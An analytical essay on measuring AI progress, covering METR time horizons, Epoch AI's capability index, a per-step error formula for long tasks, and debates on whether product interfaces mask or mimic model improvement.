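However, Anthropic's inputs were already growing before October 2025, and the earlier rate of progress reflects that growth. Inputs could explain a faster rate only if they had started growing faster. METR says it is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up, which answers the most obvious version of the objection.

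Training compute is only one input, though, and Anthropic may have added researchers, data or experiments faster than before. METR had data on headcount and several kinds of compute but could publish little of what it learned. It lists factors other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

AI's help is also partly an input that Anthropic buys, because AI agents run on chips that the company could use for something else. METR tracked how much Anthropic was spending on them. If research is faster mostly because Anthropic runs far more agents, an economist could fairly call that more input rather than better returns. The acceleration would still be real, but it would last only as long as the company could keep increasing its spending. METR's published evidence does not answer this version of the objection.

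### Catching up

Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Todd noted that its models used to lag on the ECI, and he considered a fluke or a catch-up one of the two most plausible explanations for Mythos. METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later growth look like an acceleration.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation well, since more than half of the apparent acceleration disappears when the comparison includes Anthropic's rivals. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons METR gives for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others would add scores that are a worse guide to ability.

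The choice of tests could matter too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, so it may give Claude higher scores. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores in those fields with their overall ECI, and finds that the advantage in software has been consistent across most generations of Claude. A constant advantage raises every score by a similar amount, so it doesn't explain an acceleration.

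Todd found a similar problem in revenue, which he likes as a measure because companies can't easily game it. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracked, which exclude Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But combined growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had changed its pace. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the overall rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

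METR's evidence does not rule out the possibility that Anthropic's new rate of progress comes from catching up with its rivals. Ruling that out would take more time. A company can't gain by catching up once it has caught up, so if Anthropic keeps up its new rate well after that point, this explanation will fail.

### Mythos as a one-off jump

Todd's other favoured explanation was an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier Claude models, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future gains forward by making one model much bigger than usual, but it can't keep increasing the size by that much. If that happened, Anthropic's scores should have jumped with Mythos and then continued to rise at the old rate.

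METR could check this because it had scores for three later models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

METR's evidence is strongest against this objection, since scores kept rising quickly after Mythos and training compute was not growing faster than before. But three models from one company over a few months are a small sample. Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up, though it's uncertain by how much, and the results are much weaker evidence of a speedup across the industry.

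### Why small gains matter on long tasks

There is also an argument that progress can look slow on short tests while models are getting much better at long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with LeCun's assumptions that every step of a task has the same independent chance of success, p, and that any mistake ruins the task. Where LeCun worked out the chance of finishing a task of a given length, they solve for H, the number of steps a model completes half the time:

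H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The same calculation works for other success rates, with 0.8 in place of 0.5 for a task the model completes 80% of the time.

| Success on each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. A model that went from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% would seem to be levelling off on a test of single steps, even though its task length had doubled each time.

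Compounding makes a small gain in accuracy more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve that gain. Nobody has shown that errors per step fall at the same rate as reducible loss does under the corrected Chinchilla formula. If they did, ten times the compute would remove about 34% of the errors and let a model complete tasks only about 1.5 times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made an error in more than half of its runs. That implies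 an average success rate of no more than about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit did not seem to shrink with size, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family. This result supports their main argument, because the larger models had almost no room to improve on the first step.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was perfect, so length alone caused some of the decline. It was lower still when the history contained more mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning, and suggest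 that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning fixed self-conditioning, which making models larger had not done. It also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The task was simple enough for a pocket calculator, so these results are better evidence about reliability than about the ability to manage a real project.

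### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

METR's time horizons provide a check on the formula using more realistic work. If each minute of human work stands for the same number of steps, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, however accurate the model is. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's actual figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

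The model failed short tasks much more often than the formula predicts. On 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a failure rate of 6%, but METR estimated 20%. The next model, Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern. Todd gives its horizons as 14 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%, but the formula would put the 80% horizon at about four and a half hours.

Self-conditioning can't explain the mismatch. If errors became more likely as a task went on, success would fall faster with length. The two horizons would then be closer together than the formula predicts, but they are much further apart.

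A better explanation is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose a model cannot do 16% of tasks, however short they are, and makes errors at a constant rate on the rest. With a suitable error rate, it would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as METR found. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would also fit. A model that often notices and fixes its own mistakes might fit too, since a long task would give it more chances to recover. The two horizons alone don't show which of these is happening.

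The data also have weaknesses. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve fitted to the results, so neither number is a direct count of successes at that length. The original set had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR thought the upper limit of over 20 hours for Opus 4.5 was probably noise. But the 50% horizon would have to fall from 289 minutes to about 84 for the formula to fit an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

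The mismatch between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons weakens the claim that compounding explains their growth. If models were making fewer errors on every step, both horizons would grow by the same factor. But Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. It could do more of the long tasks than they could, but it wasn't much more reliable on short ones.

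It also affects what a doubling of the horizon means. METR's curve is logistic, and for Opus 4.5 it falls slowly as tasks get longer. On such a curve, raising the success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 60% would be enough to double the 50% horizon. Under the formula, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only about 36%. Small gains do have large effects on the horizon, as Sinha and colleagues would expect, but this is partly because success depends less on task length than they assumed.

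Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to grow ever faster, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over weeks should also be able to do so over months. A commenter on his essay had come to doubt this, arguing that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a million-line project for years, because that job takes other skills. The results for Opus 4.5 fit the commenter's view somewhat better, since they suggest that the model failed some tasks for reasons other than their length.

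## The claims that interfaces imitate progress and that they hide it

Commentators disagree about how AI products mislead their users. Some claim that companies ship new features when they have no better model to offer, and that users mistake the features for intelligence. Others claim that chat windows keep people from using much of what models can already do, so a new interface can feel like a smarter model when it only gives people access to existing abilities. Either claim could be true without anyone lying, since companies release what they have ready and users judge it by what they notice.

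### Features in place of a better model

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, with demonstrations of a voice mode that could hold a fairly natural conversation. In *GPT-4o hot take*, Gary Marcus called the speech "terrific" but took the launch as a bad sign. He argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it, and that it still had no GPT-5 after 14 months of trying. A chart in OpenAI's announcement showed GPT-4o scoring close to GPT-4 Turbo, which was not hugely different from GPT-4. He concluded that OpenAI had "presumably pivoted to new features" because it didn't know how to produce the kind of advance people expected after hearing talk of exponential improvement.

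The voice mode also shows why people might mistake a feature for intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained that ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had chained three models together. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. According to *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality*, from DeepLearning.AI, this took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o handled the audio itself and took 0.3 seconds. Listeners tend to think that a person who pauses for five seconds before every answer is struggling, and the same person would seem sharper giving the same answers without the pause.

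Willison found the audio demonstrations extremely impressive, but he didn't think GPT-4o was a huge leap over GPT-4 in intelligence. In *OpenAI’s leap forward in human-like AI assistants underscores Apple’s growing peril*, published in Fortune the next day, Meyer (2024) treated the launch as a threat to Apple. One of Marcus's readers thought AI's apparent understanding was improving faster than its actual understanding.

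Marcus was right that GPT-5 was not close, since OpenAI released it 15 months later. But he was wrong about what the new features implied. OpenAI released a preview of o1 four months after his post, so it was already close to a large advance in reasoning when it demonstrated the voice mode. Another reader had told Marcus that the model might be missing because OpenAI was still training it, was worried about its safety, or was releasing improvements in small steps.

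GPT-4o is also an awkward example of a feature standing in for a better model, because its voice mode depended on a new model. The old chain of models relied on a written transcript, which leaves out tone of voice, so it could not respond to tone. A developer who builds on OpenAI's models told Marcus that he was underestimating how much the shorter delay and lower cost mattered.

The computer scientist Cal Newport later made a broader form of the claim in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, which compares pretraining to building a car and later training to souping it up. When bigger pretraining runs stopped producing much better models, he argues, companies worked on improving the models they already had. They released a confusing series of models that did better on benchmarks but didn't bring the large practical gains of earlier years. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear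 many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on guessing why OpenAI launched a product when it did. But the later training changes the model itself, so a reasoning model can solve problems that its predecessor could not, whatever interface people use. Newport's argument is therefore really about whether such gains help at work.

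### Old ability behind a chat window

*OpenAI chases Her*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, draws a different lesson from the same launch. It argues that whatever models developers train, interfaces will now be "a gating factor on our experience".

Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, argues in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* that AI is already far more capable than most people realise, a gap he calls a capability overhang. Most people use chatbots, usually free versions with weaker models. A chatbot suits a quick question, but someone who asks for one fact at work may get five paragraphs with the answer somewhere in them, plus offers to do three other things.

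Programmers have better tools, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can work alone for hours. Mollick isn't surprised, because programmers staff the AI companies and often build these tools for themselves. Other professions have only rough early versions, such as Google's Stitch for designing apps. He therefore expects that any interface that closes part of the gap "will feel like a leap in AI capability, even when the models haven't changed". He also guesses that bad interfaces cause a lot of the disappointment people express about AI.

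Mollick's main example is Claude Cowork, used together with Dispatch. Cowork gives Claude access to the files and applications on a user's computer, and Dispatch lets the user send it instructions by phone. Mollick asked it to check whether a graph in one of his presentations was up to date. It opened the presentation and searched his computer for newer data. When he gave it a link to a more recent paper, it downloaded the PDF, cut out the new graph and put it on the slide. It got stuck once, when a website blocked a download.

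Some of Mollick's readers were unimpressed. One pointed out that he must already have suspected the graph was old, and that he had to supply the link. Another said you have to "triple check everything", because even a slightly wrong briefing could ruin an important meeting. But a third reader said Cowork was already doing some of the work that kept them at a computer for about six hours a day. The complaint about checking is the most serious because it is about reliability. A new interface can make checking easier, but it won't stop the model from making mistakes.

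Mollick also uses the word "interface" broadly. Claude could update the slide because Cowork's harness connected it to his files, and that connection had little to do with what he saw on his phone.

A product can only give users abilities that the model has. If the length of tasks that models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, as *METR Time Horizons* calculates, much of what Cowork made available in early 2026 was probably no more than a year or two old. Mollick says that the models are still changing, and his argument does not support the claim that they have stalled.

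### The study of finance professionals

Mollick relies on *Precision Proactivity*, a study by Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025). They hired 38 finance and accounting professionals through the freelancing site Upwork and analysed the work of 34. Each professional had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks, and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. The professionals' prompts averaged 34 words and ChatGPT's replies 404. Experts then graded the reports on 101 subtasks.

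The researchers used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of mental effort. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the work itself, and extraneous load is the avoidable effort caused by how information is presented. To estimate intrinsic load, they scored each subtask on seven features, such as how much evaluation it required. To estimate extraneous load, they mapped the valuation task and its financial concepts, then measured how far the replies strayed from what the person was working on.

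| One standard deviation more of | Associated change in quality, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content in the report | +0.32 to +0.35 |
| Intrinsic load | about −0.15 |
| Extraneous load | −0.47 to −0.49 |

Extraneous load was about three times as strongly associated with poor work as task difficulty was. The drop in quality was 0.61 points for less experienced participants and 0.22 points for more experienced ones, though the latter is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

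Mollick concludes that the chatbot interface "appeared to be the obstacle, not the work". The study can't establish this, because everyone in it used the same interface. It also had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure the productivity gain he mentions. It found only that work containing more AI-generated content tended to get higher grades. The results are correlations, as Lepine and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a difficult part of the valuation might confuse the person, make the model's replies wander and lower the grade, even if the replies did no harm.

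Some of the results suggest that the problem lies in the model rather than the chat window. The behaviour most strongly associated with poor work was task switching, where the model brought up subtasks the person hadn't asked about. Replies that sprawled across many concepts had no clear association with quality once the researchers accounted for task switching, which fits poorly with Mollick's complaint about "giant walls of text". A developer could train the model not to change the subject, without changing the chat window. Another option, which is one of the researchers' proposals, is to keep the same model and put extra suggestions in sections that people open if they want them.

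Users also contributed to the problem. People who wrote disorganised prompts tended to keep writing them, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the model's last reply made the next prompt better or worse. They describe the load as something the user and the model build together.

There is some experimental evidence that chatbot conversations can be tiring. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people rated their effort at 2.98 on average after a complex dialogue with a chatbot, compared with 2.00 after a simple one. But the complex dialogue was longer and involved arithmetic and memory, so it would probably have been tiring in any interface. A better test of Mollick's claim would give two groups the same model and the same valuation task, with one group working in a chat window and the other in a workspace like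 Cowork.

### Sorting real releases

A release can improve the model, the interface, both or neither. The table uses "interface" in Mollick's broad sense, which includes the harness.

| | Interface better | Interface about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model better | ChatGPT (2022), GPT-4o's voice mode (2024), Claude Artifacts (2024), OpenAI's deep research (2025), Claude Code (2025) | GPT-4 in ChatGPT (2023) |
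| Model about the same | ChatGPT Canvas (2024), Claude Cowork (2026) | Price cuts, higher usage limits |

ChatGPT is the hardest to classify, because people often describe it as an old model with a new interface. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, it reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Mira Murati of OpenAI told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models OpenAI offered to developers were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in training. John Schulman, who helped build it, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who* (2023) that the models didn't differ much on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

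The launch post from OpenAI (2022), however, describes a newly trained model. OpenAI took a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and trained it further on conversations in which people wrote both sides. The post compares ChatGPT's answers with those of InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow instructions. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. A chat window could not have fixed InstructGPT's answer. OpenAI chose the example, so it may not be typical, but Liam Fedus, another of the builders, also said that the conversational data had a big positive effect. The model had improved in ways that barely showed up in standard benchmark scores.

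The other releases in that cell all came with new models. GPT-4o's improvements were mostly in audio, speed and cost. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with Artifacts, a panel beside the chat that shows the document or program Claude is writing. It announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code. OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. OpenAI said the tool ran on a version of o3, then unreleased, that it had optimised for browsing.

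Canvas is closer to a pure change of interface. It opens a separate window where the user and ChatGPT can edit a text or program together, and Digital Trends (2024) said it worked much like Artifacts. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) calls it "a new interface" and says the company built it with GPT-4o, which was nearly five months old by then. But the launch post by Karina Nguyen, who led the research on canvas, included a list of "Product and model features", so OpenAI had probably adjusted the model too. OpenAI also released canvas only a few weeks after the preview of o1, which doesn't fit well with the idea that companies turn to features when they have no better model.

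Cowork is the clearest case. Mollick describes it as a version of Claude Code for knowledge workers, and Anthropic released it in January 2026, after Claude Opus 4.5 and a few weeks before Opus 4.6. Anyone who felt that Claude had suddenly become more capable that month was probably reacting to the product. But Mollick wrote his essay at the end of March, after Opus 4.6 was released, so his impression of Cowork may partly reflect a better model.

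### Why impressions can't separate the two

Developers often change the model and the interface together because each needs the other. A voice mode that responds to tone needs a model that can process sound, and a coding agent needs a model that can take many steps without losing track of the task. Developers also train models for the products they plan to sell, as OpenAI did when it trained ChatGPT on dialogue. The interface can also influence the model after release. OpenAI asked the first users of ChatGPT to report bad answers through the interface, and planned regular updates to the model.

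An invented example shows why this makes impressions so hard to interpret. Suppose that someone could complete 30 of 100 work tasks with last year's product and can complete 60 with this year's, which has a new model and a new interface. Any of these three explanations would fit:

| Tasks completed | Mostly the interface | Mostly the model | Only the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old interface | 30 | 30 | 30 |
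| Old model, new interface | 55 | 33 | 32 |
| New model, old interface | 33 | 55 | 32 |
| New model, new interface | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The user experiences only the first and last rows, which are the same in all three columns. Telling the explanations apart would require testing the two middle rows, as researchers have begun to do with harnesses. Even with those tests, there is no single right answer to how much of the gain in the last column comes from the model, because each change adds two tasks alone but the two together add thirty.

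Claude Code is probably closest to the last column. A model that can work for hours is of limited use in a chat window if the user has to paste in every file, and a good harness can't do much for a model that loses track of the task after five steps.

Marcus and Mollick would both expect people to be impressed by a new interface on an old model, so a launch that feels like a leap doesn't show which of them is right. They disagree about whether those people can do more than before. GPT-4o's voice might make someone enjoy asking for advice without improving the advice. Cowork's work on the slide is a real gain if the new graph is correct and checking it takes less time than making the change by hand.

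### Whether buyers should care

An opinion column in The National in October 2026 argues that a slowdown at the frontier would not hurt most businesses, because they haven't used the AI they already have. If that is right, it matters little to them whether the next improvement comes from the model or the interface. The column cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one business function, but agent use was still in single digits in almost every function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which estimated that generative AI was used in 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.

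The column compares AI with electricity, which existed before manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric motors. It argues that companies first need to connect models to their data, redesign how work gets done and teach employees to delegate. Some of Mollick's readers objected to his essay on similar grounds, saying that the companies getting a return from AI were redesigning their processes rather than building better interfaces.

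The argument is fairly convincing for a company deciding what to do this year, since the company can start on that work with the models it has. But low use doesn't show that the existing models are good enough. Some employees may avoid agents because the agents aren't connected to the company's data, and others because checking the results takes longer than doing the work. The first group needs a better product or a reorganised office and could waste a year waiting for a new model, but the second group may need that model.

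The distinction matters more to anyone forecasting AI's effects. If the models stopped improving tomorrow, better products could keep making AI more useful for years, but only until people were using everything the models could do.

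## What the combined capability measures show

People using an AI product can't tell whether the model or the interface has improved, so they need tests to know whether the models themselves are still getting better. But test scores are easy to misread, and a single benchmark is a particularly poor guide to the pace of progress. Epoch AI and METR have each built a measure that combines many tests. Both measures show fast improvement continuing into 2026, but they are much less informative about how long it will last.

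### Why a single benchmark misleads

Suppose a model scores 95% on a test and its successor scores 98%. That three-point rise cuts errors by 60%, from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100, and raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) from 19 to 49. A rise from 45% to 48% is also three points, but it cuts errors by only about 5% and raises the odds from 0.82 to 0.92.

A chart of scores can therefore show a slowdown even when models are improving at a steady rate. If a series of models started at a score of 1% and their odds of success tripled every year, the yearly scores would be 1%, 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71%, 88%, 96% and 98.5%. Someone who started watching at 45% would see gains of 26 points, then 17, 8 and 3, and might reasonably conclude that the models were hitting a wall. Someone who started at 1% would first see gains of 2, 5, 13 and 24 points, and might conclude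 that progress was accelerating rapidly.

Chance and faulty questions also start to hide real differences between models near the top of a benchmark, so it can be saturated well before any model scores 100%. On a test of 200 questions, a model that can answer 97% of such questions will often outscore one that can answer 98%, although the second makes a third fewer mistakes on average. If the answer key is wrong on four of the 200, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, and a higher score may only mean that a model has learned the key's mistakes.

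### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with part of this problem by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty. Epoch AI starts with a table of models and their scores on benchmarks. Many cells are empty, since developers rarely run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and joins them with a logistic curve:

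expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is the steepness, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones.

This method can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, Model X scores 70% on an old benchmark, and Model Y scores 95% on it and 40% on a new one. Model Z takes only the new one and scores 80%. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1, Y is about 21 points above X on the combined scale, and Z is about 18 points above Y. Z is therefore about 39 points above X.

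Y's score of 95% is the least reliable part of this comparison. If Y had scored 97% instead, perhaps by luck, the gap between X and Y would be 26 points rather than 21, a difference equal to more than four months of progress at the recent pace. The index needs models that score in the middle range on several benchmarks at once, and it becomes less certain when the only links are through nearly saturated tests.

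### What a point means

The fit determines only relative positions. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every steepness. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the scores published by Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without a margin of error, so these two models apparently set the scale. A gain of 14 points is 70% of the distance between them. Zero on the scale has no particular meaning, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130.

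Each point on the index raises the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about four. The same gain would take a model from 50% to 80% on one such benchmark and from 95% to just under 99% on another.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such count is meaningful. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores are related to capability, but the same gain in score could reflect more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. He accepts that benchmarks usually rank models in roughly the right order.

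His objection is strong against claims about how fast AI is improving. A straight line on the ECI becomes an exponential curve if one plots the odds instead, and the scores don't show which plot reflects true ability. Relatedly, Naam writes that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth. The line's slope could also change because of the scale, if points above 130 represent less real improvement than points below it. The objection is weaker against claims about whether AI has hit a ceiling, because any scale that ranks models correctly would show if new models stopped beating old ones.

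The ECI also covers only what benchmarks cover. According to Infobae, METR used a similar index to estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, and gave this limitation as one reason the estimate might exaggerate the real improvement.

### The trend at the frontier

The table gives some of the scores behind Epoch AI's two growth rates: 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

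| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June version) | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | (sets the scale) |
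| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

These scores help explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was the best model without reasoning, but it came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower. GPT-5 beat o3, which was less than four months old, by only three points. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but people expecting a big jump had already seen most of that gain in earlier models.

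The comparison of 14 points with 6 is less straightforward than it looks, because the two groups mostly come from different years. Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The best score barely changed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. So progress had probably sped up before the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning may account for less of the speedup than the comparison suggests. This is uncertain, because the intervals for 2023 are wide and GPT-4's true score could be several points lower.

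The later scores show no sign of a slowdown. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose about 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose at a similar rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Short stretches of the series give only a rough estimate of the rate of progress. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the best score rose by 7.4 points in six months, or about 15 a year. Using the extremes of the two scores' intervals, the rate could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points a year. Those extremes are unlikely, but a real drop from 15 points a year to 10 would still take more than half a year to show up clearly.

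In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover checkable tasks in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

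### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measures difficulty in a unit that is easier to interpret, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks from three collections. One contained 66 small jobs from everyday software work, some lasting only seconds. Another covered cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The third contained open-ended machine learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours.

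People with relevant expertise first attempt the tasks, which gives each task a length. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's data page on the measure, also called *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a quarter as long.

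METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line implies that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, since the model may finish in minutes. METR bases its current estimates, published in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on over a hundred diverse software tasks. The horizon describes tasks like those, but people often misread it to mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

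### Running out of hard tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it had too few. In January it moved to an expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) reported that the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. But METR already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

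Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. (Todd's figure of 14 hours probably predates a correction that METR made to its statistical model.) The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put hardly any upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

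Claude Mythos Preview then reached a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported in May. That is at the upper edge of what the suite could measure. Its 80% horizon may be more informative, because the suite has more tasks of that length. Naam puts it at 4 hours, while Todd puts Opus 4.6's at 1 hour. On these figures, the 50% horizon was 14 times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 but only about 4 times for Mythos, not far above the 3.1 expected from a constant error rate. Mythos seems to have improved mainly by failing fewer of the shorter tasks. However, its 50% horizon could be an underestimate because it is at the edge of the suite, and the ratio would then be too low as well.

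On 20 November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially on the updated chart, though models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

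METR still found growth in horizons after adding harder tasks, which addresses part of Lee's worry. If the earlier rise had come only from models exhausting a short list of problems, METR would have had trouble finding the same kind of growth on a longer one. But the lengths of very long tasks are more likely to be estimates than timings, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

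The ECI offers a rough check on the pace of horizon growth. Horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. Naam passes on a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon should double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent, because the rule is based on models in METR's own sample.

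### How far the horizons can be trusted

A time horizon can only be as reliable as the human completion times used to calculate it. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample of its staff's peers. He thinks it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the benchmark.

GPT-5 shows how much the values can change. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes when the model was released. By April 2026, Lee gave it as 3 hours. The model was the same, but METR had changed the tasks and the analysis.

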